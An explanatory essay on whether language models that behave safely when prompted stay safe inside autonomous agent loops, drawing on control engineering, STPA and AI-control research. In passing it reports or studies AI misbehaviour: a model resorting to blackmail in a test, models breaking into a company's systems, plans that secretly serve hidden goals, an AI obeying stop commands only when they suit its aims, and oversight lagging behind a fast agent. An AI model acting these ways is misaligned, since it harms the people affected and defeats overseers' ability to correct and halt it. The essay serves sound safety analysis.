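# Whether prompt-driven AI models stay safe when they run in autonomous loops

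## What a prompt-driven model is and what a loop adds

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes text as input and produces text as output. On its own, a model runs only when someone gives it an input, called a prompt, and stops once it has produced its answer. Some people find this reassuring, since a program that only answers cannot start anything.

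Developers also place models inside ordinary software that carries out the model's output, for example by running a command, and sends the result back as the next prompt. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before a person looks at anything. Engineers call this cycle an agent loop, and the model and software together an AI agent. People disagree about how the loop affects safety. Older technology is relevant because trading programs, aircraft controls and power grids also contain parts that only respond to inputs, and some of those systems have failed badly.

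### One call to a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Using the model after training is called inference. The weights don't change during inference, so the model learns nothing permanent from a conversation. They change only if a developer trains the model further.

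*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains what happens in a single model call, using OpenAI's programming agent Codex as the example. Software translates the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. The model takes this sequence and produces new tokens one at a time. The call ends when software has turned those tokens back into text. A call already contains a small loop, because each new token joins the sequence from which the model computes the next. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their answer, can continue this loop for a long time. But the model produces only text, and nothing outside the call changes.

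If someone asks a model in this bare form to delete a file, it can at most return the text of a command that would do so, and the file stays until somebody runs the command. Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in its developer documentation that without tools the model "can only respond with text".

Chat software sends the model the earlier conversation again with every new message, which can make the model seem to wait between messages and remember what came before. Codex works this way too. Bolin describes its requests as stateless, meaning that the server need not store anything between requests. A product that remembers its user from week to week typically stores notes and adds them to the prompt.

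A language model on its own is a prompt-driven model. Like a thermostat or a trading algorithm, it is a reactive component, which means it acts only in response to an input.

### A failing test, cycle by cycle

The software around the model is called the scaffold, or "harness" in OpenAI's vocabulary. It builds the prompts, carries out the model's outputs and calls the model again. Anthropic's documentation gives an example of one at work. A programmer's code in the file auth.ts fails some of its tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should, so the programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts".

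Before the first cycle, the scaffold sends the model those six words along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools for actions such as running a command or editing a file. Codex also inserts a note about which folders the agent may write to.

1. The model's output is a request, in a fixed format, to run the command that starts the tests. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the command and adds the result to the context, the running text that goes out with the next call. Three tests have failed.
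2. The scaffold calls the model with the longer text. This time the output is a request to read auth.ts and the file of tests. The scaffold reads both and appends their contents.
3. The next output contains an edit to auth.ts and a request to run the tests again. The scaffold changes the file on disk and runs them. All three pass.
4. The model's output is a sentence reporting the fix, with no request in it. The scaffold ends the loop there and shows the sentence to the programmer.

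The programmer's message led to the first of these calls, and the scaffold made the other three without further input from the programmer. In each call, as in a chat, the model received text and produced text, and its weights did not change. The scaffold adds little judgment of its own. GitHub, whose Copilot agent works the same way, describes its program as "purely mechanical". The program runs the tools specified in the model's output and calls the model again.

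A loop's stop condition is the rule that ends it. In this run, the loop stopped when the model produced an output without a request. Developers can also cap the number of cycles or the money spent, make the loop halt on an error, or let a person interrupt it. A cap of two cycles would have stopped this run before the edit, with the tests still failing. Anthropic warns that without a cap, a loop can run for a long time on an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase".

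### Four things that the loop changes

In a loop, a model's outputs become actions. In a chat, the model produces an answer, which the reader can ignore. Bolin points out that a programming agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and the closing message only reports on it. The edit to auth.ts remains after the loop has ended, whether or not anyone reads the report. A scaffold can offer many more tools than a file editor. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, note that developers now give agents control of a keyboard and mouse, which in principle lets them do whatever a remote worker can do. They add that a long sequence of actions is hard to assess because each step may look harmless.

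Results also become inputs. The programmer wrote one line of the context, and most of the rest came from test reports and files. When the scaffold blocks a command, the rejection message becomes input too, and the model typically responds by trying another approach or reporting that it could not proceed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate how different such input can look from a test question. Their sample question includes a plain statement that the model's developer will replace it tomorrow, and the model must answer whether it would secretly copy itself. Their sample of an agent's input also contains news of a replacement, but the news is in a cheerful email about a new version, between lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and there is no question about copying.

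A loop also accumulates state, although the model itself keeps none. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt followed by the latest results, so text that entered the context in the second cycle is normally still there in the fortieth. When the context nears the model's maximum length, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Files last even longer, because a later run can read what an earlier one wrote. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the result path-dependent, meaning that what the agent does next depends on how it reached its current state. They say the model's internal processing changes too, because many scaffolds prompt it to plan or to split a task into parts.

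Finally, no person acts between the steps, though this is a matter of degree, since a scaffold can require approval before every command. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) distinguishes loops by what the user hands over. In the simplest, the user writes each prompt and checks each result. In a goal-based loop, the user sets a condition, such as a score that a web page must reach, and a second model checks it whenever the first one stops. Other loops start at set times. The user hands over the most in loops that start on a schedule or an event with no human present. For example, an agent might look for new bug reports every hour and work until it has dealt with them all, and the routine continues until someone turns it off. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, has loops that prompt Claude for him and says "I don't prompt Claude anymore" (quoted in Osmani,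 *Loop Engineering*, 2026).

### Thermostats and holiday replies

Engineers had terms for such arrangements long before language models. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a textbook on control engineering, defines feedback as a connection between two or more systems in which each influences the other. The arrangement is a closed loop if the systems form a cycle, and an open loop if something breaks the cycle. A boiler on a timer runs in an open loop because it heats for an hour however warm the house is. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature and switching the heater on or off. The heater changes the temperature, and the thermostat measures it again. The thermostat only responds to readings, but the whole system of thermostat, heater and room can run all winter without anyone touching it.

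Gain is how strongly a loop responds to a given deviation. One heating system might add 100 watts for each degree that the room is too cold, and another 2,000. Delay is the time an action's effect takes to reach the part that decides the next action. If a radiator needs twenty minutes to warm the air around the sensor, the system keeps adding heat after it has added enough, and the room overshoots its target temperature. High gain makes the overshoot worse. Whether the swings then die out or grow can be calculated, as discussed with the case that safe parts can form an unsafe loop.

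Both quantities have loose counterparts in an agent loop. Gain corresponds to the size of the model's correction. After one failed test, a model may output a change to a single line or a rewrite of the whole file. Delay affects even the spending cap. Claude Code can count the cost of a response only when the response arrives, so, according to Anthropic's documentation, a run can exceed its budget by that cost plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

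Feedback is also useful. The second run of the tests showed that the edit to auth.ts worked, which an agent in an open loop could not have found out. FBSwiki lists the ability to cope with uncertainty among the main benefits of feedback, and instability among its drawbacks. A Toronto Metropolitan University textbook gives an example of instability in which a live microphone is in front of a speaker. The speaker's sound enters the microphone, comes out louder and enters again. In a runaway loop like this, each cycle makes the next one larger or more frequent until something outside the loop stops it.

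Automatic email replies are closer to language models, since both the input and the output are messages. Suppose two colleagues go on holiday and each leaves an auto-responder running that answers every incoming message with a short notice of absence. Just before leaving, one writes to the other. The second colleague's program replies, the first colleague's program replies to that reply, and so on. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standards document, describes this kind of mail loop. Each program does what its owner wanted, and testing either program with a single message would reveal no fault.

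This exchange is endless but not strictly a runaway, because each message produces one reply and the traffic stays level. It becomes a runaway if each message triggers more than one reply. Moore calls this fault "sorcerer's apprentice mode", as programmers do. With two replies to every message, the tenth round has 1,024 messages and the twentieth has more than a million.

The standard's remedies are stop conditions. An auto-responder should label its messages as automatic and not answer messages that carry such a label. It should also wait several days before sending the same person the same notice again; the recommended default is seven. The label works only if one program attaches it and the other checks for it. The seven-day rule is more reliable because it breaks the loop even if only one program follows it.

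### What follows from safety when prompted

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Bengio and colleagues define the term for AI in much the same way. A safety case for a model that answers questions in a chat window therefore doesn't cover the same model running every hour with access to a command line, because both the application and the environment are new.

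If testers have prompted a model many times, under conditions as varied as they could devise, and shown that its answers are safe, can we infer that the same model, with the same weights, will be safe in a loop? Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use the term Scaffold-generalization for a narrower form of this inference, from a model's answers about described situations to its behaviour in real ones with a scaffold around it. They consider it a strong, unsubstantiated assumption, though they concede that their own evidence against it is preliminary and that the question is open. The answer matters in practice because anyone with access to a model can build a scaffold for it, and the company that trained the model controls few of these scaffolds. If safety carries over, one round of testing is enough for all of them.

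There are three views on whether a prompt-driven model stays safe in a loop. The first is that its safety carries over, because the model is still only responding to prompts, even when a scaffold sends them. The second is that safe parts can make an unsafe system, because a loop's behaviour depends on how its parts connect. The third is that the loop turns the model into an agent with goals, and that tests of the model alone reveal little about that agent.

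## The case that a model which only answers stays safe in a loop

The view that safety carries over from a prompt to a loop starts from a fact that nobody disputes, which is that the model does the same thing in a loop as in a chat. At its strongest, the argument has three premises:

1. The model has no aims between calls. Nothing runs inside it while the scaffold carries out a command, and its weights stay the same, so only text in the context or in files can carry a plan from one call to the next.
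2. A person or a program can read each output and check it before the scaffold acts on it.
3. The loop is ordinary code, and its developer can limit the cycles, the money, the tools and the folders.

If all this is true, agents will still make mistakes, but the mistakes will show up in readable text and do limited damage, and someone can stop the loop before they pile up.

Without the checks and limits, a model's lack of aims does little to show that it is safe. Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra defend a version of the argument from lack of aims in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). They call language models "plot extenders" that continue a line of events begun in the context and cannot judge whether it still makes sense. They say that giving a model tools does not by itself change this. Yet the incidents they discuss include an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail in a test and OpenAI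 models that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They dispute only that these were cases of "rogue AI". Even a model without aims, then, can evidently resort to blackmail if that is the next step in the story it is continuing.

### A tool that prints its answer

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his review of a charity concerned with the dangers of AI. The institute expected a highly capable AI to pursue a built-in goal with overwhelming force, and thought the outcome depended entirely on choosing the right one. Karnofsky replied that most software has no such goal. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

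Karnofsky said that agents and tools differ in their instructions. An agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and then executes that action. A tool makes the same calculation but summarises the result for the user. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step after it, they can have the program summarise the action instead of executing it. He saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive anyone, because neither of its steps is an instruction to bring something about in the world. He thought a tool could even help improve its own code in a loop that ended after a set number of iterations.

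Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, had already found the weak point in an email exchange with Karnofsky (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He imagined somebody connecting a trivial "master" program to a system that only answers. The program would repeatedly ask which packets to send to the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

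An agent scaffold is Tallinn's master program with a more sensible goal, and it has proved easy to write and very tempting to use. Tool AI depends on a person who reads the answer and decides whether to act. The forecast that AI will remain a tool fails if developers routinely remove that person, and they now do. Gwern had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they would, because agents are worth more. In the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, one contributor thought that only coordination could prevent this. The Future of Life Institute accordingly calls for legally binding standards to steer the industry towards tools in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025).

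Karnofsky's technical point has held up better. The scaffold is separate from the model, and a user can still set it to show each command and wait for approval. But this only supports keeping a person between the answer and the action. Karnofsky himself cited the conventional wisdom that letting a computer act in the world is extremely dangerous until people are very sure of it.

### Short tasks in separate roles

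Eric Drexler accepts running a model in a loop, but tries to divide the work into separate jobs. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he criticised the habit of treating very capable AI as the mind of a single rational agent. He later proposed "role architectures" for language models, in which software calls a model many times but gives it one bounded job at a time, with set inputs and a set range of actions. One role proposes plans, others evaluate them or carry them out, and a person chooses among the plans. The same model can fill all the machine roles, with a different prompt for each.

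The tasks are episodic, meaning that each starts with the same weights and no memory of the task before. Even long-term planning can fit this pattern, since writing a ten-year plan may be a short task. In the auth.ts example, one call might propose the edit, and another, given only the edit and the programmer's request, would look for faults. If the programmer then accepted the change, the scaffold would apply it to a copy of the code. Codex, by contrast, sends the accumulated context back with every call.

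Drexler's case allows for models that behave badly. He grants that a language model, though it has no goals of its own, can easily play a deceptive or power-seeking character, because its training text contains many of them. He also expects models that usually do roughly what people want to make occasional serious mistakes. For both reasons, he would keep the stakes of any one proposal low and have people review a plan while it is under way.

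The boundary between tasks matters most here. Some work needs lasting memory, such as a library of earlier designs, and Drexler acknowledges that the tasks are then no longer independent. He wants auditors to be able to read whatever the system stores, and concedes that this may make the system less capable. The design would fail if an error or a goal passed from task to task in stored text that looked harmless to the auditors. It would also fail if the evaluator kept approving the proposer's bad plans, which could well happen when one model fills both roles and has the same blind spots in each. Anthropic's goal-based loops divide the work in a similar way, with a second model checking the first one's work, but they leave out the person who chooses.

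### Plans in plain English

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further. In an essay for a 2023 contest on AI risk, they argue that advanced language models will tend to be safer inside a language agent than operating freely. They use "language agent" to mean a model whose scaffold stores the agent's beliefs, desires and plans in files, as ordinary sentences.

The main example for this case is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues. Each resident has a written backstory. The software records what the resident observes, uses a language model to pick out the important memories, and has the model write a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, started the day planning to run in a local election, and by evening other residents were discussing his chances. A researcher could find out what Sam intended by reading his plan.

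Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare giving a language agent its goal in plain language with reinforcement learning, which trains a system with numerical rewards. Designers sometimes reward the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. Agents that learned to open chests where keys were scarce kept collecting keys when placed where there were many keys and few chests. And nobody can simply read a network's goal from its weights. The designer of a language agent can write "Try to win the race" and rely on the model's common sense for the rest.

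Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then estimate the benefit, starting from probabilities given by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Assuming AI as generally capable as people, Carlsmith puts the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones at 0.4. If they are, he puts the chance that some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power at 0.65, the chance that this ends in humanity's permanent loss of control at 0.4, and the chance that such a loss is an existential catastrophe at 0.95. Multiplied together, these give a risk of about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide both of the 0.4s by ten and halve the 0.65, which lowers the risk to about 0.05%. When they instead halve the 0.4s and cut the 0.65 by a quarter, they get 1.9%. The risk therefore falls by a factor of 200 or a factor of five, depending on cuts they chose for illustration. The calculation shows how much readable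 plans would reduce the risk if they worked as described, but it isn't evidence that they do.

The essay considers the objection that a future model, "GPT-10", might develop its own goals and write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it can't tell which answers to slant. They add that because its weights don't change, it could follow a long-term plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them. The claim that the model isn't told about the agent no longer fits the products in use. Codex gives the model a list of tools and a note about which folders the agent may write to, so the model can tell from the prompt that its outputs become actions. Developers also use reinforcement learning on the models inside agents, so badly chosen rewards can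 again shape a model's behavior before anyone has written a goal in English.

That leaves the readable memory, which helps only if its sentences reflect what actually produces the behaviour. Turpin and colleagues found that two older models, given prompts biased towards an answer, wrote out reasoning for that answer without mentioning the bias. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce this with GPT-4, and they add that an agent's model would not receive biased prompts. This second reply seems weak to me for an agent that reads email and web pages, because whoever writes those can put biased text into its context.

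 The argument would fail if an agent's written plan were innocent while its actions served some other end.

### Engineering around the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place much less trust in the model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that whether an output is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. An attacker who wants to trick a company's employee might have a model summarise social media profiles and then write a persuasive email. Each task is innocent in itself, and only the attacker's software contains the information that shows they are part of a fraud. This counts against the premise that checking each output is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences have to be outside the model.

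They see only a limited role for having a person approve every action. The person tends to become a rubber stamp, or else a less careful competitor wins. They prefer controls from older branches of engineering and computing, several of which translate easily to the auth.ts loop:

| Control | What it does | Possible use in the auth.ts loop |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state | Restore the last working version of the code after a crash |
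| Circuit breaker | Stops operation when a measurement passes a threshold | Halt if the agent changes more than 20 files |
| Monitoring | Alerts a person to unexpected behaviour | Notify the programmer of an unusual command |
| Least privilege | Gives access only to what the task needs | Allow writing to one folder and block the network |
| Reversibility | Lets people undo actions | Make every edit on a copy |

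Some tasks are too fast for people to do. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a nuclear reactor, where narrow automated tools do the high-speed work and humans keep control of the overall system.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, partly because of how organisations adopt technology. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible", people would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before giving it consequential work. The argument therefore depends mainly on deployers installing controls, keeping them switched on, and widening an agent's access only after it has proved reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that deployers will constantly be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the added risk to restrain them. That expectation would be wrong if companies regularly gave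 loops wide access first and discovered the failures afterwards. The essay also assumes that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. An agent that could reliably defeat such a team's controls would undermine the argument even if deployers were careful.

Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent position relies less on the controls. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still favour a broad set of defences, including alignment, but say that resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes, "must become central". A society can be resilient even if some loops fail, so this claim is more modest than the claim that the loops stay safe, and easier to defend.

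### Limits on every move

When Gordon Worley proposed restricting AI that adjusts its own behaviour without a person in the loop, Jordan Reynolds objected that industry already depends on such systems. According to Reynolds, most advanced process manufacturing has used model predictive control since the mid-1990s, often with neural networks. Engineers keep these systems safe by limiting the size, direction and rate of each change.

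Model predictive control is a method of constant replanning. At each cycle, perhaps once a minute, the controller measures the plant and uses a mathematical model to predict what different sequences of moves would do over the next hour. It picks the best sequence but carries out only the first move. Then it measures again and makes a new plan. For a furnace with a fuel valve, the calculation might look like this:

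- Minimise the sum of (predicted temperature − target)² + *w* × (change in valve position)² over the coming hour.
- Keep the valve between 10% and 90% open.
- Move the valve by at most 2 percentage points a minute.
- Keep the predicted temperature below 900 °C.

The engineer chooses *w*. A larger value penalizes big moves more heavily, which lowers the gain. The other three lines are constraints, and the controller searches for the best plan that satisfies them.

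Suppose the valve is 40% open and a broken sensor reports that the furnace is far too cold. Without the rate limit, the controller might open the valve to 90% at once. The limit slows this to 2 percentage points a minute, so the valve takes 25 minutes to reach 90%. That gives an operator or a separate alarm time to detect the fault, and the valve will not go past 90% even if neither does.

The temperature limit is less dependable. The controller sets the valve, so it can always keep the valve within its limit. It can only predict the temperature, and a disturbance or a poor model may push the real temperature past its limit. Engineers often make such limits soft, so the controller may exceed them at a heavy penalty in its calculation, because a strict limit could leave it with no permissible plan. The firm guarantee therefore covers only the controller's moves, and the furnace may still overheat.

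Decades of use are good evidence that an optimiser can run in a closed loop without a person approving each step. However, Reynolds gives no accident rates, and plants typically have separate shutdown systems, so their safety is not due to the controller alone.

The method carries over to language agents where there is something to count, such as money spent or emails sent per hour. It is much harder to measure how large a step a command is, since a command that deletes a folder can be as short as one that lists its contents. The rate limit protects the furnace because heat builds up gradually as the valve opens, and a similar limit on an agent helps only when harm builds up over many steps. Reynolds's argument depends on a measurable quantity that tracks the harm. If a loop did serious damage with every number inside its limit, that would refute the argument for that use. Making actions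 reversible would partly fix this weakness, since a backup turns deleting a folder from a very large step into a small one.

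## The case that a loop of safe parts can be unsafe

In the plants that Reynolds describes, engineers limit what each controller may do. Specialists in system safety doubt that such limits are enough, because parts that each do their job can still cause an accident together. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a mild example from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, so the parked cars were disabled when the ferries sailed. Ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Nothing had broken, and neither the cars nor the ferries had aims of their own.

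### When the parts add up

Engineers have long handled complicated systems by taking them apart, studying the pieces and combining the results. This works for weight, since an aircraft weighs what its parts weigh together. Composition is the same step applied to safety, an inference from the safety of each part to the safety of the whole. According to Leveson and Thomas, taking a system apart gives the right answer only under four conditions:

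- Each part operates independently.
- A part acts the same when examined alone as it does in the whole.
- The parts are not subject to feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
- Engineers can examine the interactions two at a time and combine the results.

An agent loop violates the condition about feedback by definition. It is harder to tell whether the model acts the same alone as in the loop, because testers choose the prompts when they examine it alone. Good behaviour on those prompts is evidence about the loop only if the loop produces similar ones, which depends on the files, tools and other programs around the model.

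A part can meet its specification and still help to cause an accident. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its written requirements, but it treated sensor noise from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The requirements didn't mention the noise. One could object that the software was therefore never safe, because its specification was incomplete. That is fair, but the missing requirement was about the legs, and nobody could have found it by studying the software alone. The objection preserves the claim that safe parts make a safe whole only if a part's safety depends on everything connected to it.

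*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) distinguishes safety from reliability, which is the probability that a part does what its specification requires. Testing a valve can establish its reliability, but whether the plant is safe depends on how the valve's behaviour affects the rest of the plant. The same valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. Reliability can even work against safety, as when an operator has to ignore a bad procedure, and so be unreliable, to prevent an accident.

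### Complexity and coupling

After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two properties make some systems prone to disaster. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot understand in time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly changes others. AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety website, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has started.

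*Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought them inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short commentary on the book, sensibly corrects this account by adding that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, and an accident also needs an event to start it.

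The same language model can be part of a loosely or tightly coupled system. If an agent edits a copy of a website's code and a programmer reviews the copy the next morning, a bad edit doesn't affect the live site overnight. If the agent can publish its edits at once, and other programs react to the live site within seconds, a bad edit may have spread before anyone reads it. Complexity grows with the number of tools, because each tool's result enters the context and can affect every later call.

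Perrow's remedy was modularity, dividing a system into units so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the rest. Drexler's separate roles for language models follow a similar idea. Perrow wanted to abandon systems that could cause a catastrophe and couldn't be divided, such as existing nuclear plants. He thought adding safety devices also adds complexity, which causes new accidents.

Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They accept that the argument applies to backup parts and extra protective devices, but point out that other measures make a system simpler. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. On this reasoning, taking an unneeded tool away from an agent is a better first step than adding a second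 model to monitor how the agent uses it.

Perrow's theory also covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. He didn't count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because management failures caused them; Fukushima's operator had ignored warnings. Damage done by an agent after its owner switched off the approval prompts to save time would not count either. And his definition requires at least two failures, but there were none on the ferries.

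### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers accidents in which no component fails. It treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller sends commands to a process and uses feedback to keep it within safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Controllers can themselves be controlled. For example, an automatic brake controls the wheels, the pilots supervise the brake, and air traffic control directs the pilots. Each controller also has a process model, which represents the state of what it controls. If that model is outdated, the controller can issue a harmful command while working exactly as designed.

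STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is this model's method for finding hazards. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control loops, work out how each command could be unsafe, and then look for reasons a controller might issue it anyway. Leveson and Thomas say a command can be unsafe in only four ways, and that this list is provably complete. They illustrate the list with an aircraft's automatic brake. The last column of the table below applies it to a scaffold that can pause an agent.

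| How the command is unsafe | Automatic brake | Scaffold that can pause an agent |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | No braking after landing | No pause when the agent starts deleting the wrong files |
| It does harm when given | Braking during a normal take-off | A pause halfway through moving a database |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking too long after touchdown | A pause after the files have gone |
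| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Brakes released before the aircraft has slowed enough | The agent resumes before anyone has found the fault |

The same command to brake is safe or unsafe depending on whether the plane is landing or taking off, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that checking each output is not enough. The table does not include the controller's goals, so the controller could be a thermostat, a pilot or a language model.

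Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, plus many more. The additional scenarios often involved software and did not require anything to fail. However, Leveson and Thomas are leading proponents of STPA, and identifying more possible accidents does not necessarily mean that fewer will happen.

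### Losing control of a coding agent

Since 2025 several researchers have applied these ideas to AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, made an early attempt with an AI agent and found causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, connect the method to the fear that people will lose control of AI. In STAMP, controllers have by definition lost control of a system that has left its safety constraints. Barrett and colleagues stress that each AI in a system might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. They expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent, because an AI can act much faster than the people who supervise it.

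They study only a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI, and they leave out interactions among several agents. An accident without a goal is one of several possibilities in their framework. In another scenario, an AI has aims of its own and obeys a stop command only when the command doesn't conflict with those aims.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, study a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, people can lose control even if the off switch works, because the person in charge may press it too late.

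They give two ordinary reasons for a late stop. The person may see the danger at once but have to wait for the company's decision procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing agents' sessions after they end, so a warning can arrive after the company has accepted the agent's code. Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 180 actions in that time.

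A much slower loop runs through the code itself. The agent writes code, a reviewer accepts it, and the agent later reads it as background for another task. Over months, the tests, the documentation and the reviewers' sense of what normal code looks like increasingly reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent has a systematic bias, the bias ends up in the tests that should catch it. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar drift in the company's rules. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove alarms that never found anything. Each change is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, so they all weaken the safeguards. This can happen without any component failing or the agent having a strategy.

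Carlucci and colleagues say they haven't confirmed that any of these patterns occur. They had no operational data and don't estimate how likely the patterns are. They used language models to suggest candidate scenarios, and dropped one that proved unrealistic given the safeguards they assumed the company had. Their work lists patterns to look for, and only the companies have the records needed to check for them.

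*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. People can lose control because an indicator lags behind events or because they act at the wrong moment, even if no AI gains any control. The paper concludes that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses, and that the potential for them has long existed. But by this broad definition, a railway that can't keep to its timetable has also lost some control, so the conclusion doesn't show how serious the losses from AI would be.

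### A correction that arrives late

None of these analyses says how large an effect is. Small calculations can at least show what the size depends on, starting with delay.

Suppose a unit that can both heat and cool keeps a room at its target temperature. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm at step t. At each step the unit removes *k* times the deviation it measures, so *k* is the gain:

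x(t+1) = x(t) − *k*·x(t)

Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − *k*. The deviation shrinks toward zero if that factor is between −1 and 1, which means *k* must be between 0 and 2. At *k* = 1.2 the unit overcorrects, but the deviation still shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step, from 1 degree to −0.2 and then to 0.04.

Now suppose the measurement is one step old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − *k*·x(t−1)

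If the deviation is multiplied by the same number λ at every step, λ must satisfy λ² − λ + *k* = 0. When *k* is above ¼, the solutions are complex numbers, so the temperature swings back and forth, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √*k* per step. The swings die out only if *k* is below 1. At *k* = 1.2 the factor is about 1.095, so they grow by about 9.5% a step. After a sudden deviation of 1 degree, successive peaks are about −1.4, 1.9, −2.6 and 3.3 degrees.

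An engineer who tested the unit with fresh readings would approve a gain of 1.2, but the same unit would fail in a room where the readings were one step late. Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0* cites the general rule that, with a delay of *d* steps, the gain must stay below 2cos(*d*π/(2*d*+1)). This limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with one step, about 0.62 with two and 0.15 with ten. Fresher readings or smaller corrections fix the problem. At a gain of ¼, the room settles without swings even when the readings are one step old.

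A comparable agent might add servers to a website when traffic is heavy. If the traffic figures are ten minutes old, the agent may keep adding servers because the figures don't yet reflect the ones it has already added. The formula can't predict this, because it applies only when every correction is a fixed multiple of the error, and a language model's corrections aren't. Unlike the heating unit, the model also has a record of its earlier actions in its context, so it may wait for them to take effect. In practice, swings also don't grow forever, because the heating unit has a maximum power and the agent has a budget. The calculation proves that a loop of sound parts can be unstable, but it doesn't show how often agent loops are unstable.

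### Actions that set off other actions

Imagine one agent that fixes bugs and another that tests the result and reports new bugs. Suppose each fix leads to *n* further fixes on average, because it breaks something else. The first fix leads to *n* more, those lead to *n*², and so on. If *n* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1/(1 − *n*)

One bug report then produces 2 fixes in total at *n* = 0.5, 10 at *n* = 0.9 and 100 at *n* = 0.99. If the number of follow-up fixes from each fix follows a Poisson distribution, a tester would have to observe several hundred individual fixes to tell 0.9 from 0.99.

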